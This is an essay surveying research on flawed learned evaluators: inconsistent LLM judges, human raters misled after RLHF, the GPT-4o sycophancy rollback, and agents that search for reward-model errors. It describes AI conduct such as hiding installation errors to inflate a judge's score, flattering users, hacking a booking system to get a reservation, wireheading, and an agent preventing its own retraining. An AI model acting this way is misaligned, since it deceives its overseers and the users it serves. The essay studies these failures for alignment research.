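A reward model that scores responses separately can't have cyclic preferences as long as the wording stays fixed, because each response has the same score in every comparison. A judge that compares two responses directly could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person might form such preferences about cars. If speed is the most noticeable difference between A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, a different quality decides each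 comparison.

Developers nevertheless often use pairwise judges because, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes, their verdicts tend to be more stable and closer to human judgements than absolute scores are. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two language models compare answers from three chatbots at a time and counted how often the verdicts formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo formed one in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23% of cases, whichever chatbots it compared, which is barely below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and relied on biases, such as favouring the answer in a particular position. But they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, and cycles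 still occurred, so position bias can't be the only cause.

A judge's preferences can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with the same probability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each probability implies a score gap of 1, so the gap between A and C should be 2, and the judge should prefer A to C with probability 0.88. If that probability is only 0.55, which implies a gap of 0.2, no set of scores fits all three probabilities.

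*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses a method that splits such verdicts into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms a cycle. In this example, the best-fitting scores are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. The cyclic part is the remaining preference of 0.6 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. It is larger than the 0.4 gap between neighbours in the ranking, even though the judge's verdicts put A first, B second and C third.

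Cycle rates vary widely among other judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of comparisons between long answers, GPT-4o formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges that compared summaries. At least half of the documents produced no cycles, and most of the cycles came from a few documents whose summaries typically differed only slightly in quality. Those cycles probably arose because the judge had too little basis for ranking the summaries, not because it had firm but circular values.

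Moral choices are a harder case, because there is no agreed ranking to recover. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested language models on pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle. A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the test has to allow for some variation. In a random utility model, each answer comes from a complete ranking, but the ranking can change from one answer to the next. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of these can hold at once, and their three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Three probabilities of 0.6 are therefore acceptable, even though the majority verdicts form a cycle, but three of 0.9 are not, because they add up to 2.7. The paper compared the language models' choices with three such models of variable but transitive choice, and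 found that the choices often didn't fit a single scale of moral wrongness.

Xu and colleagues deal with cycles by having the judge compare every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. An agent that used the fitted scores could not be money-pumped among those options, but the fitting does not determine what the judge prefers. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, all three get the same score. A reward model trained on such verdicts would also look coherent whether or not the judge was.

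### Testing without an answer key

When an attack finds a response with a suspiciously high score, someone still has to judge what the score should have been. A consistency test doesn't require that judgment. If two descriptions of the same thing get different scores, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it when correct answers are hard or impossible to get.

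Chess is well suited to consistency tests because the rules determine which positions are equivalent. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning it by 180 degrees doesn't change who should win. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 500 pairs of pawnless positions related by such a turn. Nearly half of the original positions allowed castling, so the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to check that the two positions in each pair were about equally good. They counted a model as consistent on a pair if its two evaluations were within three pawns of each other, a generous margin in chess. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models dated from late 2025, and only one reasoned before answering.

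Across 3,000 attempts, the models declined to evaluate a rotated position 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those 1,367 refusals, the models said that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. They had misread the string of letters and digits that represents the board. This is a visible error of description, like the caption that misled LLaVA about the number of turtles.

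In earlier tests that Hu and colleagues review, the chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero sometimes evaluated equivalent positions differently too. Another group found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper, and that for each position there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. Deeper search also improved KataGo's judgement of rings.

A consistent error passes these tests. A Go program that misjudged a ring equally badly on a rotated board would still lose the game, and a reward model that gave credit for padding in every paraphrase would still be rewarding padding. But a failed test can reveal an error even in an agent whose evaluator constitutes its own values, where no game result or judge's verdict can determine the right score. The tester only needs to know whether the agent itself thinks the two descriptions refer to the same thing,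 not what A is worth. If the agent gives them equal scores once it knows that both refer to A, its earlier scores rested on a misperception. If it knows this and still pays for the description it scores higher, it values the description itself.

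## Human judges whose mistakes are learned as values

Reward models learn from judges, who also see only a description of what they judge, such as a video, a log file or an argument about a long story. When the description misleads a judge, training can pass the mistake on to the reward model.

In a well-known case from 2017, a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp a ball. Paul Christiano and colleagues published their method of training agents on people's comparisons that same year. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains that the judges watched the hand's attempts on video and sometimes approved when it was only in front of the ball.

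The judges wanted a grasp and were wrong about whether they had seen one, which is misperception. A reward model that gives a high score to a hand in front of the ball predicts their verdict correctly. An agent that ranks its plans only by that reward model may represent the hand's position accurately and still prefer to leave it in front of the ball, which is misvaluation by the judges' standard. A second camera would have corrected the judges' mistake, but it would not change the agent's preference, because the agent already has the position right.

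Better cameras don't prevent every mistake by a human judge. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines a user who asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, mistaken only about how the AI got it.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

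Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect in people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

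The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after training | People's overall error rate, before → after |
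|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people were paid more for correct decisions and spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics, and one person cited these as a reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test written by the person checking them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

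In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious flaw in the experiment's code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the language model. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The language model could do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model answered "A" almost every time in some runs and "B" almost every time in others.

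They then reran the version with general chatbot preferences, giving both networks the full story and switching to a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was again near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

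*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real people with little time can't check a long article either. That defence has some merit, since this research is about judges who can't check the facts. But the original paper did not mention either limit and presented its set-up as standard practice. Its figures for human error are still evidence that answers tuned to sound right can mislead people, but they are weak evidence of how often training produces such answers when the reward model has the information it needs.

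### What the judge believed and what the judge wanted

If developers knew what a judge believed had happened, they could treat the verdict as a judgment of that event. For example, a judge who approved the robot hand because it seemed to be gripping the ball has given good evidence that grasping is desirable, so developers could reward actual grasping.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this into mathematics. A judge sees an observation o, such as a log file, and gives a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might lie behind it. If G(s) is how good the judge would consider s to be, the observation is worth

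Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

The judge then compares observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these averages as scores. Ordinary training leaves out B and treats the judge's verdict as being about what really happened, so the reward model learns how good a course of events looks to the judge.

Lang and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways when the same events always produce the same observation. If training selects a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't, then compared with a truly best policy, the selected one must make the judge overrate it more (deceptive inflation), give up real value so that the judge underrates it less (overjustification), or both. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

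In their main example of deceptive inflation, an AI installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The judge sees only the log. The reward is 1 for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. A failed attempt subtracts 5. The AI can run the installation with a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts a further r. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the AI may have stopped after installing the drivers or may have hidden a failure. The judge assigns probability p to the hidden failure.

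One imaginary judge is suspicious but doesn't mind hidden errors, with p = 0.6 and r = 0. A second is more trusting but minds them a great deal, with p = 0.3 and r = 5.

| What the log shows | Suspicious judge's score | Trusting judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, nothing about CUDA | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−4) = −2 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2 |
| Nothing at all | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−5) = −3 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3 |
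| Drivers installed, CUDA failed | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, no drivers | −5 | −5 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |

The two judges give every log the same score, so they will make the same comparisons however many a developer collects, and the developer will train the same AI from either judge. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, while showing them appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, so the AI learns to hide errors. This does no harm if the judge is the suspicious one, because both policies are then really worth 3.5, but if the judge is the trusting one, hiding errors is really worth only 1.

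A developer could tell the judges apart by asking how likely each thinks it is that a failure was hidden. But knowing a judge's beliefs is sometimes not enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI used the command that hides errors. If the judge considers both cases equally likely, a score of 11 for that log is consistent with valuing each at 11, but also with valuing a success without the command at 1 and a success with it at 21. An AI trained on the second set of values would use the command every time.

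Lang and colleagues tried both approaches in four small simulations. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the answer. They also had to supply the beliefs themselves, and nobody can list the probability a real person assigns to every possible sequence of events.

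Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features. The judge has a weight for each feature, and scores a piece of work by adding up the weights of the features the work seems to have. This factors the judge into a description, which is the perceived features, and values, which are the weights.

One of their examples concerns computer code with a security hole. To put numbers on it, suppose a judge gives working code 2 points and would take off 10 for a security hole. If the judge misses a hole in working code, the code still scores 2. If the judge misses every hole, the scores fit any weight for security holes, including +10. But if the judge notices the hole in another piece of working code and scores it −8, the difference between the two scores gives the weight of −10. The developer can then correct the first score to −8 as well, although the judge never found that hole.

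The correction depends on knowing which hole the judge noticed and which the judge missed, and on choosing sensible features. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" always fits, but a developer would need to know what is good before using it. They suggest taking features from inside a large AI model instead, because a person's features might be simple combinations of the model's. No experiment has yet tested this proposal.

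### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All these methods assume that judges tend to choose whatever seems better to them. The methods need some such assumption because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone does not determine a unique reward. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour perfectly and has to recover p and R from it.

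Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The judge who approved the robot hand may have wanted the ball grasped and been fooled. The judge may also have seen the hand correctly and wanted it in front of the ball, or wanted the opposite of a grasp and always chosen what they liked least. More observation wouldn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the judge does next.

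Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of p and R, and their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has p and R can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complicated than the behaviour. One has a planner that always produces the behaviour and a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that just takes the highest immediate reward.
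3. The pair that people would recognise as correct has to contain more. It has to record, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs. It also can't distinguish the correct pair from its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, because putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program's length.

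The third step is a conjecture supported by examples, and the first two depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol and every absurd pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a language designed to make the correct pair short would already encode that pair.

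A more natural reply is that people regularly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which desires are sensible and which mistakes are understandable. They see room for a compromise in which the observer starts by assuming that people are roughly rational and uses the data to correct the details.

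The result also affects the test of giving someone the facts. If a judge withdraws approval after seeing the robot hand from a second camera, most people would conclude that the judge had wanted a grasp all along. This conclusion assumes that the better-informed verdict is the one that reveals the judge's wishes. The assumption is mild and hard to do without, but it is still needed, because the withdrawal is only more behaviour and a judge with reversed values could have done the same.

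### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automatic test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based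 on the users' response. The release finished on April 25, and the company began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The reward signal may have reflected what users approved of quite accurately, but it is harder to say whether the users were mistaken. Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job and open a café, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. If the user gives a thumbs-up because they took the praise for an honest assessment, they have made a mistake of fact, of the same kind as seeing a grasp that isn't there. If they enjoy praise and don't much care whether it is honest, the thumbs-up records a real preference.

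One could test this by telling users that the model praises nearly every plan and asking them to choose again between its reply and a franker one. Those who switched would have been mistaken about the praise. OpenAI reports no such test. Both groups probably existed, but total counts of thumbs-up can't separate them.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a different diagnosis, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This treats the problem as a conflict between what users like now and what they will be glad of later. The later view may be better informed, since by then the café has opened or failed. But months of flattery can also change what satisfies someone, so the later view isn't automatically a better standard.

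OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour also discouraged sycophancy, so by that standard the update was wrong even for users who knowingly preferred it. In their case, "misvaluation" describes a disagreement between them and the company.

### Pictures that fool people

People are also learned evaluators, shaped by evolution and experience, so a search might find inputs that fool them directly. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which image changes that fooled hardened classifiers also changed what people reported seeing.

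People can see these changes if they look. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out how surprising it is that such a limited change, in the right direction, can make one kind of animal look like another.

Much smaller changes to a picture have a slight effect on people's judgements. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes an experiment in which people saw two pictures and had to choose the one that looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. One had been altered so that a group of computer vision models would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. Alterations that are hard to spot shifted people's choices by about 2 to 3% towards the picture altered to be classified as a cat, and larger alterations shifted them more.

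Sohl-Dickstein concludes that people should worry more about AI-made video and text designed to addict or enrage a particular person. That may well be a danger, but these experiments didn't test for it. Participants answered questions about what a picture looked like, and nobody measured what they wanted or how good they thought anything was. Someone who is afraid of dogs might back away from a cat that an attack has made to look like a dog. Their fear of dogs hasn't changed, and a clear look at the original photograph would stop them from fearing the cat. In the mushroom machine's terms, the attack changed the probability but not the utilities.

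Dai's suspicion that human values have adversarial examples could still be right. To show it, an experimenter would need an input that changes how good people think something is while they still describe it correctly. For example, two groups could read different versions of an argument for the same policy, one of them found by searching for whatever wins approval. If both groups gave the same answers about what the policy does and whom it affects, but the group that read the searched version rated the policy much higher, misperception would be a poor explanation. The searched version might still have drawn attention to a good reason that the other left out. To check, the experimenter would have to show both groups both versions and see whether the difference remained.

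## Agents that choose plans by their own learned evaluator

In most of the cases so far, something outside the evaluator searched its inputs, such as an opponent at the Go board, an attacker with access to the scores, or a chatbot in training. An agent that ranks its own plans by a learned network does this search itself, without any attacker, when it imagines possible futures and looks for the one with the highest score.

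### Errors found in imagination

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, describes the danger under generous assumptions. People can judge outcomes perfectly, but their judgements are expensive, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of them and keep training it while the agent learns. The agent's only aim is to get high scores from the reward model. If that model were also perfect, the agent would do just what people want. Jenner asks what happens if the reward model is wrong only about situations unlike its training data.

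Feedback normally corrects a reward model that overrates a situation. The agent tries something new that scores too high, people rate it lower, and the reward model learns from their ratings. But an agent that can predict the results of actions it has never taken can find an overrated situation while planning and go straight to it. If the result is a catastrophe, the correction comes too late. The agent might also foresee that people will retrain the reward model. If the current reward model gives low scores to the futures that follow retraining, the agent has a reason to prevent the retraining.

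In Jenner's example, the agent reads the reward model's parameters, calculates which state of the world would score highest, and works out how to bring it about. Jenner doesn't expect this exact plan, but uses it to show how strongly a capable agent could optimize for a high score. Jenner suggests that the top-scoring state might be like the images researchers get by adjusting an image until a classifier's "dog" output is as high as possible. Such an image looks more like a Dalmatian than random noise does, but it isn't a picture of a dog. A better reward model might have a top-scoring state close to one that people would like, but nobody knows how close it would need to be.

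Jenner considers several remedies. More capable reward models might make fewer mistakes, but they would have to score correctly everything a planner could think of, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. Developers could lower the scores of strange situations, as Yu and colleagues did with strange chatbot answers. Detecting that a situation is strange is easier than scoring it correctly, but the agent would then look for bad situations that the detector classes as ordinary. Even a perfect detector would make the agent oppose good changes just because they were new. Planning by the average score of several reward models fails wherever most of them err in the same direction, and planning by their lowest score also penalises novelty.

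The reward model could also score how the agent reaches a result, so that searching for the reward model's weak points would lower the agent's score. But the reward model would have to detect the search, and the agent would have an incentive to disguise it. Finally, developers could keep the agent close to plans that people already use, much as the KL penalty does for chatbots. An agent limited to a few approved plans would be safe but not very useful. Jenner thinks the problem is probably serious and is unsure whether any method based on learned rewards can solve it.

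The reward model mispredicts what people would say, but the agent need not be wrong about anything. It can know exactly what situation its plan would produce and prefer that situation because the reward model scores it highly.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents that aim at high evaluations. They imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour ("evaluation-child"), or about actually working hard and behaving well ("value-child").

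At first the two boys act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he finds its flaws. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model slightly overrates plans that involve standing near the gym teacher. Later he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Because he chooses plans by their ratings, he has a strong incentive to do this. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they involve no work.

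The evaluator that evaluation-child exploits is a calculation he uses to plan. He never touches his real mother's brain or interferes with a reward signal. The argument also doesn't rule out using evaluations in training, since a mother could praise hard work and end up with value-child. Turner and Baker add that simple goals don't help, because an agent that aimed at high ratings for petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses would also look for flaws in the ratings.

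Turner and Baker argue that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to fool it. They are responding to the common argument that a good evaluator can keep up because judging is easier. In a later essay, Turner gives a personal estimate of about 95% that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent.

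Wide search can also lead an agent with apparently good values to choose a bad plan. Turner uses "shard" for a learned influence on decisions, and gives the example of an agent whose diamond shard responds more strongly the more diamonds it expects a plan to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real diamond activates the agent's concept of a diamond at 1 and an odd speckled crystal at 5. A plan for 1,000 diamonds then scores 1,000, and a plan for 300 speckled crystals scores 1,500. If the agent considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score, it makes the crystals.

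This evaluator has two parts: a concept that describes the object, and a shard that prefers more of whatever the concept detects. If the agent's aim is real diamonds, the error is in the description rather than the preference, so it is a misperception.

### Choosing how widely to search

Turner's solution is that an agent can also choose how to search for plans. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds has an afternoon to plan. It could compare ten improvements to its furnace, and it expects the best of them to have a rating of 110 and yield about 100 diamonds, allowing for the optimizer's curse. Or it could search a billion unrestricted plans. The top plan would have a rating of a million, but the agent estimates that only one such rating in 100,000 is accurate, so the expected yield is 10 diamonds. It therefore chooses to compare furnace improvements. An agent that wanted high ratings would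 choose the wider search, because the top plan would be rated a million whether or not that rating was accurate.

Turner outlines a rough program for such an agent. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes at a time, and adopts the first that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It stops when it can't find an improvement. The final plan may be to run a different kind of search.

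The calculation requires the agent to treat its own ratings as fallible, which raises the question of what they could be wrong about. In a comment on the argument, Vivek Hebbar suggested treating the evaluator as an approximation to an ideal utility function. The evaluator could then predict that the top-rated plan from a very wide search would score badly on the ideal function. Another commenter replied that nobody has a specification of their own ideal, so it's unclear what a person is supposed to be approximating. Turner doesn't accept the ideal either, and holds that a person's values are just the shards.

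That answer works better for diamonds than for most values. The agent can use its world model to predict what a laboratory would find in a speckled crystal, which gives it a check independent of the rating. If the value were kindness, the agent would need some other way to test whether a highly rated act was really kind, and it may have only another shard's evaluation to use.

### Values that need not be robust

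In a follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that values don't have to work in every situation. Someone's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as grabbing candy when they see it, planning how to get some when they are hungry and their blood sugar is low, and salivating when they are hungry and hear the word "candy". If the last rule disappeared, the person would still like candy. An evaluator used to search over all plans has to be more reliable, because the agent will choose a bad plan if an error gives that plan the highest score.

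Even a serious flaw may do little harm if the agent knows about it. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he is in a particular holiday home with his wife. If he knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away and try to get rid of this tendency.

On this view, Turner writes, values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". It makes no sense to "maximise my liking for candy", because a collection of rules has no total to maximise. Searching for whatever makes the relevant neurons fire hardest would produce an adversarial input, which probably wouldn't involve any candy.

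Turner accepts that value-child can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that an operation would help him concentrate, and let a friend perform it. Shards can also mislead one another. Someone who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying it will help the economy, which makes the part of them that cares about other people favor the purchase too. This is close to an attack from inside, because the desire for the laptop leads them to describe the plan in a way that gets it past their concern for others.

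One commenter objected that all this describes immature agents. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island, where he takes his lessons by video and his grandmother never disciplines him. The old cues for working hard are gone. A capable child would notice what his habits had been for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, and plan for it in his new surroundings. An explicit goal can have a maximum, so the problem of extreme search comes back. The commenter expects a very capable agent to eventually combine all its shards into one utility function, perhaps with results that one wouldn't expect from its early behaviour.

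The reply was that the choice to adopt a goal must come from existing shards, which continue to influence how the agent pursues it. People who take up a moral philosophy rarely drop the values they grew up with, and those values would make them reluctant to try. The commenter thought this was true mainly of people who don't take their philosophy very seriously. Neither side had a way to tell which kind of agent training would produce.

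### Replies from Byrnes and Shah

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's objection applies to a particular kind of evaluator, a simple one that nobody updates, that considers only a plan's results, and that faces a vast range of plans. An evaluator could also mark a plan down for being "sketchy". It could compare the plan with a billion stored patterns and average their grades, so losing a few patterns would matter as little as losing one of the candy rules.

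Byrnes also argues that the contrast between the children depends on ignoring the programmer, who wants diamonds by their own definition. One design pursues what its evaluator classifies as diamonds, and the other, which corresponds to value-child, pursues what the agent itself classifies as diamonds. Either classification can differ from the programmer's. If the second agent finds a clever new way of making what it classifies as diamonds, it would not classify the method as an exploit, but the programmer may.

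Byrnes distinguishes two easily confused claims about an agent with an internal evaluator. One is that the agent does what its evaluator favours, which is nearly a tautology, like saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. The other is that the agent thinks about its evaluator and aims to make the output high, which is true of some hedonists but not of people in general. Turner agreed with much of this and clarified that he was criticising agents for which the evaluation is the main or only goal. His criticism doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, although that person is using an evaluation.

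Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objects more generally that any AI capable enough to be very useful will act on plans that some process has strongly selected. If the selection is slightly off target, the results can be bad, whether the target is an evaluation or a value. Considering only two or three plans doesn't avoid this, he argues, because something had to select them from all the rest.

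Shah questions whether the mother would succeed in producing value-child. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in ever harder courses and his marks get worse. Similarly, a developer might reward an agent for making diamonds when it has only put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and so teach it to value pictures. Or the developer might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the agent might later cover everything in clear quartz.

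Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side, replied that if an agent aims at high evaluations, developers must both give it the right aim and build an evaluator that it can't exploit. If the agent aims at diamonds, he argued, developers only have to give it the right aim, because it will then use its own intelligence to avoid being wrong about diamonds. Shah answered that instilling the right aim and building a good evaluator both depend on judging the agent's plans accurately during training. Developers who can't tell real diamonds from pictures can't instil the right aim, and those who can tell them apart already have a good evaluator. Shah admitted that this argument was loose, and that instilling a value might require much less accuracy than building an evaluator that withstands the agent's search for plans that exploit it. Foster ended up thinking that value-directed agents were more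 promising on balance, though not obviously so.

Shah and Turner never settled another of Shah's examples, in which an agent that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves slightly more impurities. The agent has so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so it considers how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency has led it to test the limits of its own concept of a diamond. Turner answers that this agent wants to avoid errors about diamonds, while an evaluation-directed agent seeks errors out. Shah replies that, for both agents, something is an error only relative to a standard. An agent that only wants to believe it has diamonds isn't making a mistake by its own standard when it deludes itself, and it too might plan carefully, for example by checking that brain surgery won't replace it with someone else.

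Shah is right that an agent can want to avoid errors without knowing which stones it is misjudging. Turner's distinction still matters for the speckled crystals, because the agent can find out what they are made of and that could change its plan, although knowing their composition wouldn't settle how many impurities are too many.

### Agents that control what they observe

More formal work on the problem began earlier, with agents that can interfere with their own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box" between an idealised agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

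An agent that seeks reward gets the reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show the maximum, 1, for ever. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r the average reward the agent would get in a world with the box if it left the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without one. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

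P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, it needs to be at most 67% sure that the box exists.

An agent with a goal does the same if the goal refers only to its observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with each step of delay. If the agent can fake success in 3 steps and would need 10 to achieve it, the box is worth trying even if the chance that it works is only 1 in 128. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

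The reward-seeking agent can fake the reward and let all other information through, so it may not be deceived about anything, including what is happening outside. Ring and Orseau comment that the agent is just doing its job from its own perspective. If its environment can also change its program, then in a simplified case its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about keeping its program intact.

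Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to be well, so he avoids anything that would stop him from knowing how they are. A film of happy dogs would be no substitute. The agent still needs an accurate model. A person who makes the perceptual error of taking a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

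Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with a fuller treatment, compare two ways of using a reward function. An agent can predict its future rewards and add them up:

Σₖ γᵏ × rₖ

Here rₖ is the reward it expects to receive at step k, and γ is again the discount factor. Or it can imagine what it will do and observe, and score that with the reward function it has today, Rₜ:

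Σₖ γᵏ × Rₜ(actions and observations up to step k)

They call the first approach simulating evaluations and the second evaluating simulations. In one of their examples, a factory robot sticks up coloured tape in a pattern that its reward function wrongly scores as a finished job. The table adds Hibbard's design and uses invented scores.

| Plan | Predicts future rewards | Applies today's reward function to observations | Values finished jobs in its model of the world |
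|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the job | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the reward function to pay 100 for anything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stick up the tape | 50 | 50 | 0, if the model represents it as tape |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but the tape still fools the agent. Turner therefore says that the two children differ in some other way, because evaluation-child also scores imagined futures directly with his current evaluator. Hibbard's design handles the tape only if the agent's model describes it correctly, and a planner that searches widely enough may find a pattern that its model also mistakes for a finished job.

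### Which corrections the agent would accept

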